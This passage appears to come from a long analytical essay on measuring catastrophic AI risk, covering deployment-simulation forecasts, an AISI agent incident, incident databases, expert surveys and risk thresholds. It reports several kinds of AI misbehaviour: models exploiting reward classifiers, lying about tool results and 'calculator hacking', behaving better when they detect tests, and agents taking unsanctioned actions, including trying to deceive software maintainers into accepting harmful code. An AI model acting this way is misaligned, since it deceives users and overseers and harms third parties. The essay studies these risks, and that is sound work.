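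Kwa and his co-authors measured several open reward models and found their tails consistent with light tails, though they warned that future reward signals might differ. Their result concerns average reward and is not an argument against tail training, because moving 0.1% of probability to the top of the distribution hardly changes the average of the worst 5%. Heavy-tailed errors at the bottom would be an argument against it, because a model could then raise its tail average considerably just by avoiding harmless answers to which the reward model wrongly gives very low scores.

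The experiments provide only indirect evidence on which kind of error dominates. Chaudhary and colleagues trained and tested their models with the same classifiers, so a model that exploited a classifier's errors would appear to have improved. In one example from the paper, a review calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the tail-trained model continues the review by saying the acting "was fantastic and I loved". The classifier gives this contradictory text a good score.

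Liu and colleagues checked their results with a separate judge, Gemma 4 31B, which rated their adjustable model about as highly as models trained for each setting. This makes it less likely that the match depends on one reward model. But the judge did not compare extreme settings with mild ones, so the check does not test whether errors get larger further into the tail. Liu and colleagues suggest having people score a set of answers to each prompt and then averaging the worst scores, which would test this directly.

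Zhao and colleagues found some evidence against the objection when they read outputs by hand to choose their thresholds. Most outputs below the thresholds were plainly bad, while nonsense and irrelevant text usually scored low but above the thresholds. In their study, a more extreme cut-off made a low score a more reliable sign of a bad output, although it missed some harmful ones. But the models were small and wrote at most 100 tokens. A larger model might cause harm in ways that a reward model scores as good. Such answers would not enter the tail at any level, so tail training could not remove them.

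## Records from deployed systems and incidents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose or generated the prompts, so the results apply to real use only to the extent that those prompts resemble real ones. A developer with a released product can reduce this problem by testing new models on its users' conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They took random conversations with one ChatGPT model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. A judge model then checked the replies for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. The share of replies in each category was the forecast for that category.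 They checked the forecasts by running the same judge on the newer model's real conversations. In all, they used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

The method's simulated conversations don't look like tests. This is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to spot tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional evaluations but only 5.4% of real conversations. It flagged the simulated conversations at a rate close to that for real ones.

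Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because the rates run from about 1 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies. Any forecast that separates common categories from rare ones will have one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the rates of GPT-5.2, the previous model.

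The better evidence for the simulation is that it can predict whether a category's rate will rise or fall. Among categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 84% of cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers fewer categories. Where both methods applied, the simulation was right 12 times out of 13 and the usual test 7 times. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremist content, where it recorded a failure rate of 0.0% for all four models, so it could not show any change.

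The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The largest forecast error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and also wrong about the direction. Williams and colleagues blame most of their largest errors on differences between the test environment and the live service, and estimate that without these differences the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They froze the final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's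 release but before looking at the outcomes.

The simulation scored better than the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 in 11 of the 20 categories, but worse on average. The score was the likelihood of the observed counts, which gives common categories most of the weight. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low, and it was penalized about 40 times as much as the forecast for extremism, which was 3.5 times too low. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average. Someone worried about catastrophe would probably want a score that gives rare categories most of the weight.

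### What a rate per 100,000 leaves out

Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. This rules out only kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations. At that rate the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and the researchers assume they would notice any new kind that appears at least ten times. The chance of fewer than ten cases is 0.5%, so if there are up to ten new kinds, the total chance of missing one stays below 5%. The rule of three would give a limit about seven times lower, but it applies only to a known behaviour and a perfect judge.

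A service that handled a billion conversations could therefore produce about 28,000 cases of something just below the threshold. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it.

The sample also excludes a lot of traffic, including business accounts, software that calls the models directly, conversations with attached files, temporary chats and users who don't share their data. People with something to hide have a reason to prefer some of these options. If the excluded traffic made up a fifth of the total and had 20 times the failure rate, the true overall rate would be 4.8 times the measured one.

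Coding agents are probably the most important exclusion for catastrophic risk, because they can take actions as well as write text. Replaying an agent's work safely requires another model to imitate the files and services the agent uses. Williams and colleagues tested such imitation in a separate experiment on OpenAI's internal coding traffic. A model comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing.

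The 20 rates count each case once, however severe it is. They add up to about 1,206 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 1,444 for GPT-5.4 (a reply can fall into several categories), so the newer model is 20% worse by this count. But GPT-5.4 had a lower rate of helping with violent wrongdoing, and it comes out safer if each such case counts more than about 27 times as much as any other. If the extra weight goes to extremist content instead, GPT-5.4 looks worse at any weight. Severity also varies within a category, since advice on winning a bar fight and advice on planning a massacre could each count as one case of violent wrongdoing.

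### Ten runs, nineteen actions or one incident

A count of incidents depends on whether the evaluator treats a run or an action as one case. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which seven models worked as agents with internet access. An agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Both actions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must belong to Anthropic's Mythos 5.

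| | All models | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 122 | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 10 (8%) | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Actions per run | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0 |

The 8% and the 0.16 are both correct, but neither describes any particular model well. AISI adds that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, because most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Counting lines of activity instead might give a single serious incident in 122 runs, or 0.8%. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind, so the usual confidence intervals would be unreliable for any of these figures.

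AISI was most concerned about one agent's attempt to get harmful code into public software by deceiving its maintainers. None of the rates reflects this concern. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The severity of the whole episode is therefore about zero if it is measured by the harm done, but this one attempt may outweigh all the other actions together if severity includes what could have happened with a less careful reviewer. For example, if the code would have caused 1,000 units of harm and one in ten reviewers would have accepted it, the expected harm was 100 units.

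The 8% is also not a failure rate for ordinary use, because AISI deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' safety filters, and a mistake in some task instructions made the exercise appear impossible to solve by permitted means. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list of 44 cases, instead grades severity by the oversight needed to stop an agent. Its compilers cannot rule out much worse incidents that nobody reported.

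### Severity in incident databases

Public databases collect incidents of all kinds, mostly from news reports. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, includes alleged harms and near misses. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 148 new entries in the database from May to July 2026, the last numbered 1,618. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats such counts as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because many incidents go unreported.

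A lower bound on the number of incidents does not measure risk. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that the number of reports depends on the rate of harm per use, the amount of use, and the share of harms that people report. If reports double, any of the three may have doubled. Self-driving cars in California are a rare exception, because companies must report both collisions and miles driven.

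Selective reporting can also distort the tail. Suppose true severities have a Pareto tail with index $a$, and the chance that an incident gets reported is proportional to its severity raised to the power $c$. The recorded severities then have an index of $a-c$, up to the point where every incident gets reported. With $a=1.5$ and $c=0.6$, the recorded index would be 0.9, so a distribution with a finite mean would look like one with an infinite mean.

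No one appears to have published a fit of a severity distribution to AI incident records. The closest available data are the ratings in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which score ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT uses a language model to assign these ratings from reports in the AI Incident Database. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analysed 1,498 of these incidents in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. They use only the order of the ratings, because the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

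This caution is sensible, but estimating a tail index requires amounts of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only ten have a rating of 5. If we simply add the ratings, the ten worst incidents total 50 and the mildest total 1,166. If each step on the scale means ten times as much harm, the ten worst incidents together account for 86 times as much harm as all the mildest ones. Choosing the spacing of the scale therefore amounts to choosing a severity weight.

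Giudici and colleagues rank the ten kinds of harm without choosing a spacing between the severity ratings, but their ranking also depends on the measure. One score rises as the ratings become more severe. For direct harm, it ranks malicious content first and environmental harm last. The other measures capture how unevenly incidents are spread across the five ratings, and one of them exactly reverses the ranking of all ten kinds of harm.

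The reversal occurs because nearly all incidents have the same low rating for environmental harm, which makes their spread across the ratings about as uneven as it can be. Environmental harm scores 0.461 on the second unevenness measure, just below the 0.462 it would score if every incident had the same rating. Giudici and colleagues suggest that the high-scoring kinds of harm may deserve closer attention, but they warn that a high score does not mean greater severity. The warning is more persuasive than the suggestion, because a kind of harm can top this ranking by having almost no severe incidents on record.

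### Borrowing a tail from cyber losses

Insurers have the same shortage of data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that no systematic claim histories exist yet for AI agents. It uses records of other losses, including cyber insurance claims, as a guide to how large losses from agents might be, but not to how often they would occur.

The tails fitted to cyber losses are very heavy. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) cites two studies that put the tail index between 0.6 and 0.7. Each tenfold cut in the tail probability multiplies the loss at that quantile by 27 if the index is 0.7, and by 46 if it is 0.6. At these indices the mean is infinite, so the average of past losses does not converge as the record grows. With an index of 0.65, a record 100 times as long would typically have an average about 12 times as high.

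Some dispute that the mean is infinite, because the world contains a finite amount of money and so nobody can suffer an infinite loss. Chen and Wang accept that losses are finite but reply that infinite-mean models often fit the data better, and that capping the losses can give varying or misleading results. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021), in a preliminary analysis of losses from 2008 to 2020, finds infinite-mean tails across most business sectors, which could make cyber risk uninsurable. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from such a model.

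The estimates are also uncertain. Chen and Wang describe a study of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud and system failures, in eight lines of business. The estimated tail index was below 1 in six of them, but significantly below 1 in only two.

With a tail index of 0.65, the mean of capped losses depends mostly on the cap. Raising the cap a hundredfold makes the mean about five times larger, and past losses contain little information about where the cap should be.

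Cyber losses are only an analogy for AI catastrophes, and a tail index for single losses does not account for many people suffering losses at once. Suppose each of 1,000 customers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that more than ten customers have one is about 1 in 100 million. If all the losses share a single cause, the chance that all 1,000 customers have one is 1 in 1,000. The expected number of losses is one in both cases. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) describes how a newly discovered way to hijack AI tools could spread across many users. It concludes that there are too few past AI catastrophes to estimate how strongly extreme losses coincide, so only stand-ins such as cloud outages are available.

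### What a clean record can show

Nothing in these records comes close to a disaster with a million deaths. How reassuring this is again depends on the counting unit. Suppose a service handles a billion conversations a day for four years without causing a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the probability of catastrophe is below about 2 in a trillion per conversation. At 365 billion conversations a year, that bound still allows up to a 53% chance of a catastrophe in the next year. Treating the record as four years without a catastrophe, rather than 1.5 trillion conversations, gives the same 53%.

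Even this bound assumes that the risk stays constant, but new models can behave quite differently from old ones. Calculator hacking, for example, was three times as common in GPT-5.4 as in GPT-5.2. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

Observation is more useful for the steps that could lead to a catastrophe. A single incident can show that a behaviour is possible, and AISI's incident showed that agents can deceive real people without being told to. If a step happens often enough to count, such as agents exceeding their instructions or reviewers missing harmful code, its measured rate can replace a guess in a larger calculation. Estimates of the later steps, which nobody has seen, still depend on assumptions.

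A clean record can also refute very high estimates. If the chance of catastrophe were 90% a year, the probability of four clean years would be 1 in 10,000. But a clean record can't settle a disagreement between estimates of 1% and 0.01% a year. Under those estimates, the probability of four clean years is 96% and 99.96%, so the record gives little reason to revise either one.

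## How the summary statistic changes the risk reported by expert surveys

People often ask experts about catastrophic AI risk because a record without catastrophes can't be used to distinguish an annual risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

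Across all 1,489 answers to AI Impacts' three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%. The 49% who answered below 10% contributed at most 4.9 percentage points to the mean, so at least 73% of the mean came from those who answered 10% or higher.

### The same answers as 5%, 16% or 70%

The gap was wider in the previous survey. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to the same question in 2023. The standard error of the mean is only about 0.6 points, so the gap is not due to chance. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the middle 90% of these answers as 0% to 70%. A writer could therefore use the same data to report a risk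 of 5%, 16% or, for the most worried twentieth of researchers, at least 70%. (Choosing a cautious percentile of one analyst's own uncertainty is a separate matter.)

Most of the press reported the 5% figure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the January 2024 headlines as variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Some outlets mislabelled the figure. IT Brew (2024) called it an "average estimate" and IFLScience called it the "mean prediction", though the mean was more than three times as high.

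The median describes a typical respondent, and it stays the same if the most worried people raise their answers from 50% to 90%. The mean is the probability of catastrophe for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, so it is the figure that person needs to calculate expected deaths.

The median also moves in jumps because respondents tend to give round numbers. It doubled between the two surveys, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about an eighth. If one in 50 respondents in the pooled 2024 answers had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. The doubling could therefore reflect a small change in opinion.

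The gap between the mean and the median depends on how far a group's answers are skewed towards high values. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety who attended a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. The question covered any cause, so these figures are not strictly comparable with those for AI alone.

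*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using a question similar to the one AI Impacts asked. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question, and the median and mean of their answers were almost the same.

| Group | Median | Mean | Mean ÷ median |
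|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 3.2 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | 10% | 18.3% | 1.8 |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | 25% | 34% | 1.4 |
| Harvard audience | 40–60% | 50.5% | about 1 |
| 241 language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 1.0 |

Among the human groups, the choice of group affects the estimate more than the choice of average. The median is five times as high for the safety leaders, most of whom chose their careers because they thought the risk was high, as for the 2023 researchers. The Harvard audience was also self-selected.

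AI Impacts has a better defence against this criticism. In its *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that the invitation did not mention risk and that 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5%. However, only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 and about 10% in 2024 took part, so the views of most researchers remain unknown.

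The middle 90% of the language models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, but this agreement is weak evidence about the risk. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written. Counting them as 241 additional experts would make the pooled opinion look far more settled than it is.

### Five forecasts and three averages

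Suppose five forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 12.2% and their median is 1%. Another way to combine them uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the $n$ forecasters' odds together, takes the $n$-th root, and converts the result back to a probability:

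$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}.$$

For the five forecasts, $o$ is 0.0102 and $p$ is 1.0%. The table shows how each average responds when one forecast changes.

| Change to the five forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Highest rises from 50% to 90% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Lowest falls to 1 in a trillion | 12.2% | 1% | 0.03% |
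| Lowest becomes zero | 12.2% | 1% | 0 |
| Lowest forecaster drops out | 15.3% | 5.5% | 3.2% |

Changing one expert's forecast from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a trillion barely changes the mean, but it can greatly reduce the geometric mean of odds.

Jaime Sevilla argued for the geometric mean in *When Pooling Forecasts, Use the Geometric Mean of Odds* (2021). One of his arguments is that it gives the same answer whether forecasters update on new evidence before or after pooling. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, and then both see evidence that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Each forecaster's odds rise tenfold, so the geometric mean of their odds does too, and the pooled probability rises from 9% to 50%. With the arithmetic mean of probabilities, the order matters. Updating before averaging gives 50%, but averaging first gives 25.5%, which the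 evidence then raises to 77%.

This argument is weaker than it looks. If the two forecasters represent models that were equally likely to be right before the evidence, the evidence should also change the weights on the models. The evidence was about five times as likely under the pessimist's model as under the optimist's, so the weight on the pessimist's model rises from 50% to 83%. The weighted average of the updated forecasts is then also 77%, which removes the inconsistency.

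A more practical argument is accuracy. In *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a rule on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events from more than 1,300 people. The rule takes the geometric mean of odds and raises it to a power, which usually moves the result further from 50%. The reasoning is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is therefore too cautious. The rule was more accurate than several common alternatives, although part of its advantage may come from the power rather than the geometric mean. With a power of 1.5, the pooled forecast in the example would fall from 1.0% to 0.1%.

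Toby Ord, who co-wrote the argument about flawed risk calculations, objects that the geometric mean can give too much influence to people who report tiny probabilities. A well-calibrated forecaster would need very strong evidence to say 1 in a trillion, but scientists often report their model's number without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong. In the table, one such scientist's forecast lowers the pooled forecast from 1.0% to 0.03%. Allowing for model error, as in Ord's earlier example, would raise that scientist's forecast to about 1 in a million and the pooled forecast to 0.4%.

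### Does accuracy on ordinary questions carry over?

Forecasters can use the outcomes of elections and wars to learn which pooling rule works best, but they can't check this for extinction. For the five forecasts above, the geometric mean of 1.0% would score better on the usual squared-error measure than the arithmetic mean of 12.2% if events with forecasts like these happened less than 6.6% of the time.

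A test on 69 events also reveals little about very small probabilities. If every event had a 1% chance, there would be a 50% chance that none of them happened, compared with 93% if every event had a 0.1% chance. Seeing none would favour the lower estimate by less than two to one. Real tests include many events with higher probabilities, but these mostly measure how well forecasters can tell a 20% chance from a 60% chance.

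Forecasting skill also seems to depend on the subject. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Both AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, underestimated the progress, but superforecasters did so by more. This undermines the assumption that the group with the best general record should get the most weight on AI. It doesn't show that superforecasters also underestimate extinction risk, since a person can expect fast progress and still think it safe.

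The accuracy results seem to support using the geometric mean when well-calibrated people answer ordinary questions. They support it much less for extinction, because many forecasters have no relevant track record and the lowest forecasts may come from neglecting model error.

### How Froolow's model gets a low estimate

The pooling rule can also matter within a single model. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides an AI catastrophe into six steps, such as whether developers have strong incentives to deploy powerful systems and whether misaligned systems would escape correction. Multiplying his probabilities for the steps gives a probability of catastrophe of about 5% by 2070.

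In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), the essayist Froolow replaced the single probability for each step with a range of answers from a survey. His simulation repeatedly drew an answer for each step and multiplied them together to get the risk. He summarised the results with the geometric mean of odds and got about 1.6%, assuming the relevant kind of AI is built. His explanation was that most combinations of answers describe a world where the risk is low, and a few describe one where it is high.

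Critics raised a strong objection to this use of the geometric mean. Suppose there is a 50% chance that we live in a world where the risk is 20% and a 50% chance that it is 0.2%. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 10.1%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 2.2%. Sevilla's argument concerns people who each have some evidence. Froolow's simulated worlds are possibilities with no evidence to combine, so an analyst should average their risks, weighting each by its probability.

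The other disputed assumption is that the answers to different steps are independent. Someone who thinks AI systems are hard to align may well think they would also be hard to stop, but independent draws can mix one person's pessimism about alignment with another's optimism about control. In an invented six-step model, half the respondents give 90% for every step and the other half give 30%.

| Average | Steps drawn independently | Each respondent's answers kept together |
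|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.7% | 26.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Drawing the answers for each step independently cuts the mean by a factor of almost six. Doing this and also switching to the geometric mean lowers the estimate from 26.6% to 2.0%, using the same answers. Keeping each respondent's answers together makes little difference to the geometric mean, so a test that reports only this average could wrongly suggest that the independence assumption is harmless.

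Some respondents' answers may be correlated because of general optimism or gloom, which is not evidence about AI. A defender of independent draws could point this out, but it would be a reason to discount those respondents' answers, and mixing them with other people's answers is a poor way to do that.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated the probability of various disasters. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could revise their forecasts, but this did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38%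 for the median superforecaster. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

The choice of average changes the result even more than the choice of group. The next table covers the two groups' combined 156 non-zero forecasts of extinction from AI. It expresses the forecasts as a constant annual risk, and the last column shows the cumulative risk from 2023 to 2100.

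| Average | Annual risk | Risk over the whole period |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.4% |

The mean annual risk is 22 times the geometric mean, a larger gap than the one between the experts' median and the superforecasters', which differed by a factor of about eight, with the experts higher. Forecasts of the risk over the whole period varied widely, with one in 20 below about 1 in a million and another one in 20 above 37%.

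Another seven people gave a probability of exactly zero, which would make the geometric mean zero if included unchanged. The 0.0055% in the table leaves them out, but this excludes the least worried people, six of whom were superforecasters. Replacing each zero with the smallest non-zero forecast gives 0.0023%. The treatment of seven forecasters out of 163 can therefore more than halve the geometric mean, and a reader may never see how they were treated. Including the zeros lowers the arithmetic mean only from 0.120% to 0.115%.

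The geometric mean of odds is undefined for the AI Impacts survey because answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and calculating it would mean multiplying zero by infinity. To use it, an analyst would have to choose limits for the extreme answers, and those limits would affect the result.

An expert who answers exactly zero probably means "too small to bother with" rather than "impossible". The median handles such answers best, since their exact values don't affect it as long as they are below the middle. Anyone who uses the geometric mean should report it with several substitutes for zero.

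### Odds, percentages and other wordings

These comparisons assume that people have a fixed probability in mind, but answers can change greatly with how the question is asked. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then gave the probability of extinction from AI in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

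The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it is unclear which affected the answers. A lightning statistic may help people think about small numbers, or it may just shift their answers towards 1 in 300,000.

Grace doubts that the effect explains the AI Impacts results. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher probabilities, which would be surprising if more thought usually led people to tiny numbers. As far as she knows, the effect has been seen only once, and even if others replicated it, the lower answers would not necessarily be more reliable. These are good reasons not to divide the survey's results by a million, but they don't establish which format gives more accurate answers.

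The effect of the format also depends on which average is used. If only a tenth of respondents switched from 5% to 1 in 20 million, the geometric mean of odds would fall by a factor of four, but the arithmetic mean would fall by half a percentage point.

Smaller changes in wording also affected the AI researchers' answers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of them how likely extinction or disempowerment was to result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than the general case. But the median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, and the mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2%. Different people answered the two questions, but the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Naming a cause may have raised the estimates by making the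 outcome easier to imagine.

In another question, respondents were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, possibly because having to leave room for other outcomes lowered the highest answers. The medians alone would suggest that the question format made no difference.

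The phrase about disempowerment makes it less clear how severe an outcome respondents have in mind, so two people can both answer 20% while expecting very different amounts of harm. Grace says it is unclear how much of the reported probability is for literal extinction. One of the safety leaders surveyed in 2026 put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not make the future bad.

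### What changes when the severity is fixed

A question with a stated threshold avoids some of this ambiguity. From May to June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports median probabilities of 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the general public.

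Superforecasters were therefore slightly more pessimistic than experts about a disaster of this size, whereas in the 2022 tournament they were much less worried than experts about extinction. The surveys took place four years apart with different participants, so opinion may have changed. The pattern would also make sense if superforecasters expect accidents to be common but unlikely to grow until they kill everyone. In that case, which group is more worried about AI depends on the severity of the disaster.

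The panel also considered catastrophes in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's probabilities under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's summary says that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030.

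Together, the answers give two rough points on an exceedance curve. By 2050, the median expert gives a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or the equivalent damage, and a 1–5% chance of one with more than about 800 million deaths. The death threshold rises by a factor of 16 million, but the implied number of events falls only by a factor of about 20 to 100. A Pareto tail through these points would have an index of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, making it much heavier than the tail fitted to cyber losses, which has an index of 0.6–0.7. This comparison is rough because an event can meet the lower threshold through damage alone, and the medians for different questions may come from different people. But if experts hold views like these, expected deaths depend almost entirely on the largest disasters and very little on the 62% figure.

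Dividing the risk into categories can also change the total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Without special efforts to reduce the risks, they gave 18 of the 24 a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With practical safeguards, they still put five above 10%.

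The chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but it could be little more than 10% if they were different descriptions of the same few events. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at most a one in four chance of an AI-driven event by 2031, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times lower. The groups of experts differ, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, someone who adds up probabilities from a list of overlapping risks can easily count the same catastrophe several times.

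## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

Estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% is separate from deciding whether 3% is too high. Regulators of factories, aircraft and nuclear plants make such decisions using risk thresholds, which set the highest acceptable probability for a harm of a given severity. People who want similar limits for AI often start from these thresholds.

### Limits in other industries

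The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. It treats risks in the top band as unacceptable whatever their benefits, except in rare cases. It allows risks in the middle band for the sake of their benefits, but the operator must keep them as low as reasonably practicable. It usually asks for no further action on risks in the bottom band.

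HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* puts the top boundary at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. The bottom boundary is 1 in a million for both. Actual risks are normally far below the top boundary. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, and HSE admits that the top boundaries rarely affect decisions.

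The requirement for the middle band usually matters more. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors of chemical sites that an operator must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million and mentioned a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of 10. An operator close to the top boundary might therefore have to spend up to £16.5 million per death prevented.

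*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in the US, aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has general safety goals, but for many decisions its staff look at two kinds of accident, those that damage the reactor core and those that release a large amount of radioactive material early on. Its *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for plants that want to change their approved design or operation, gives benchmarks for both.

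| Event | Counted per | Limit or benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, UK | person and year | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public, UK | person and year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accident with 50 or more deaths, UK | industrial site and year | 1 in 5,000 |
| Failure that prevents safe flight and landing, US | flight hour | 1 in a billion |
| Damage to a reactor core, US | reactor and year | 1 in 10,000 |
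| Large early release of radioactive material, US | reactor and year | 1 in 100,000 |

The aviation limit looks by far the strictest, partly because it covers a single hour of flight and a large fleet flies many hours. A limit for AI would have the same problem. A service with a billion conversations a day could meet a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations and still have one catastrophe a day on average.

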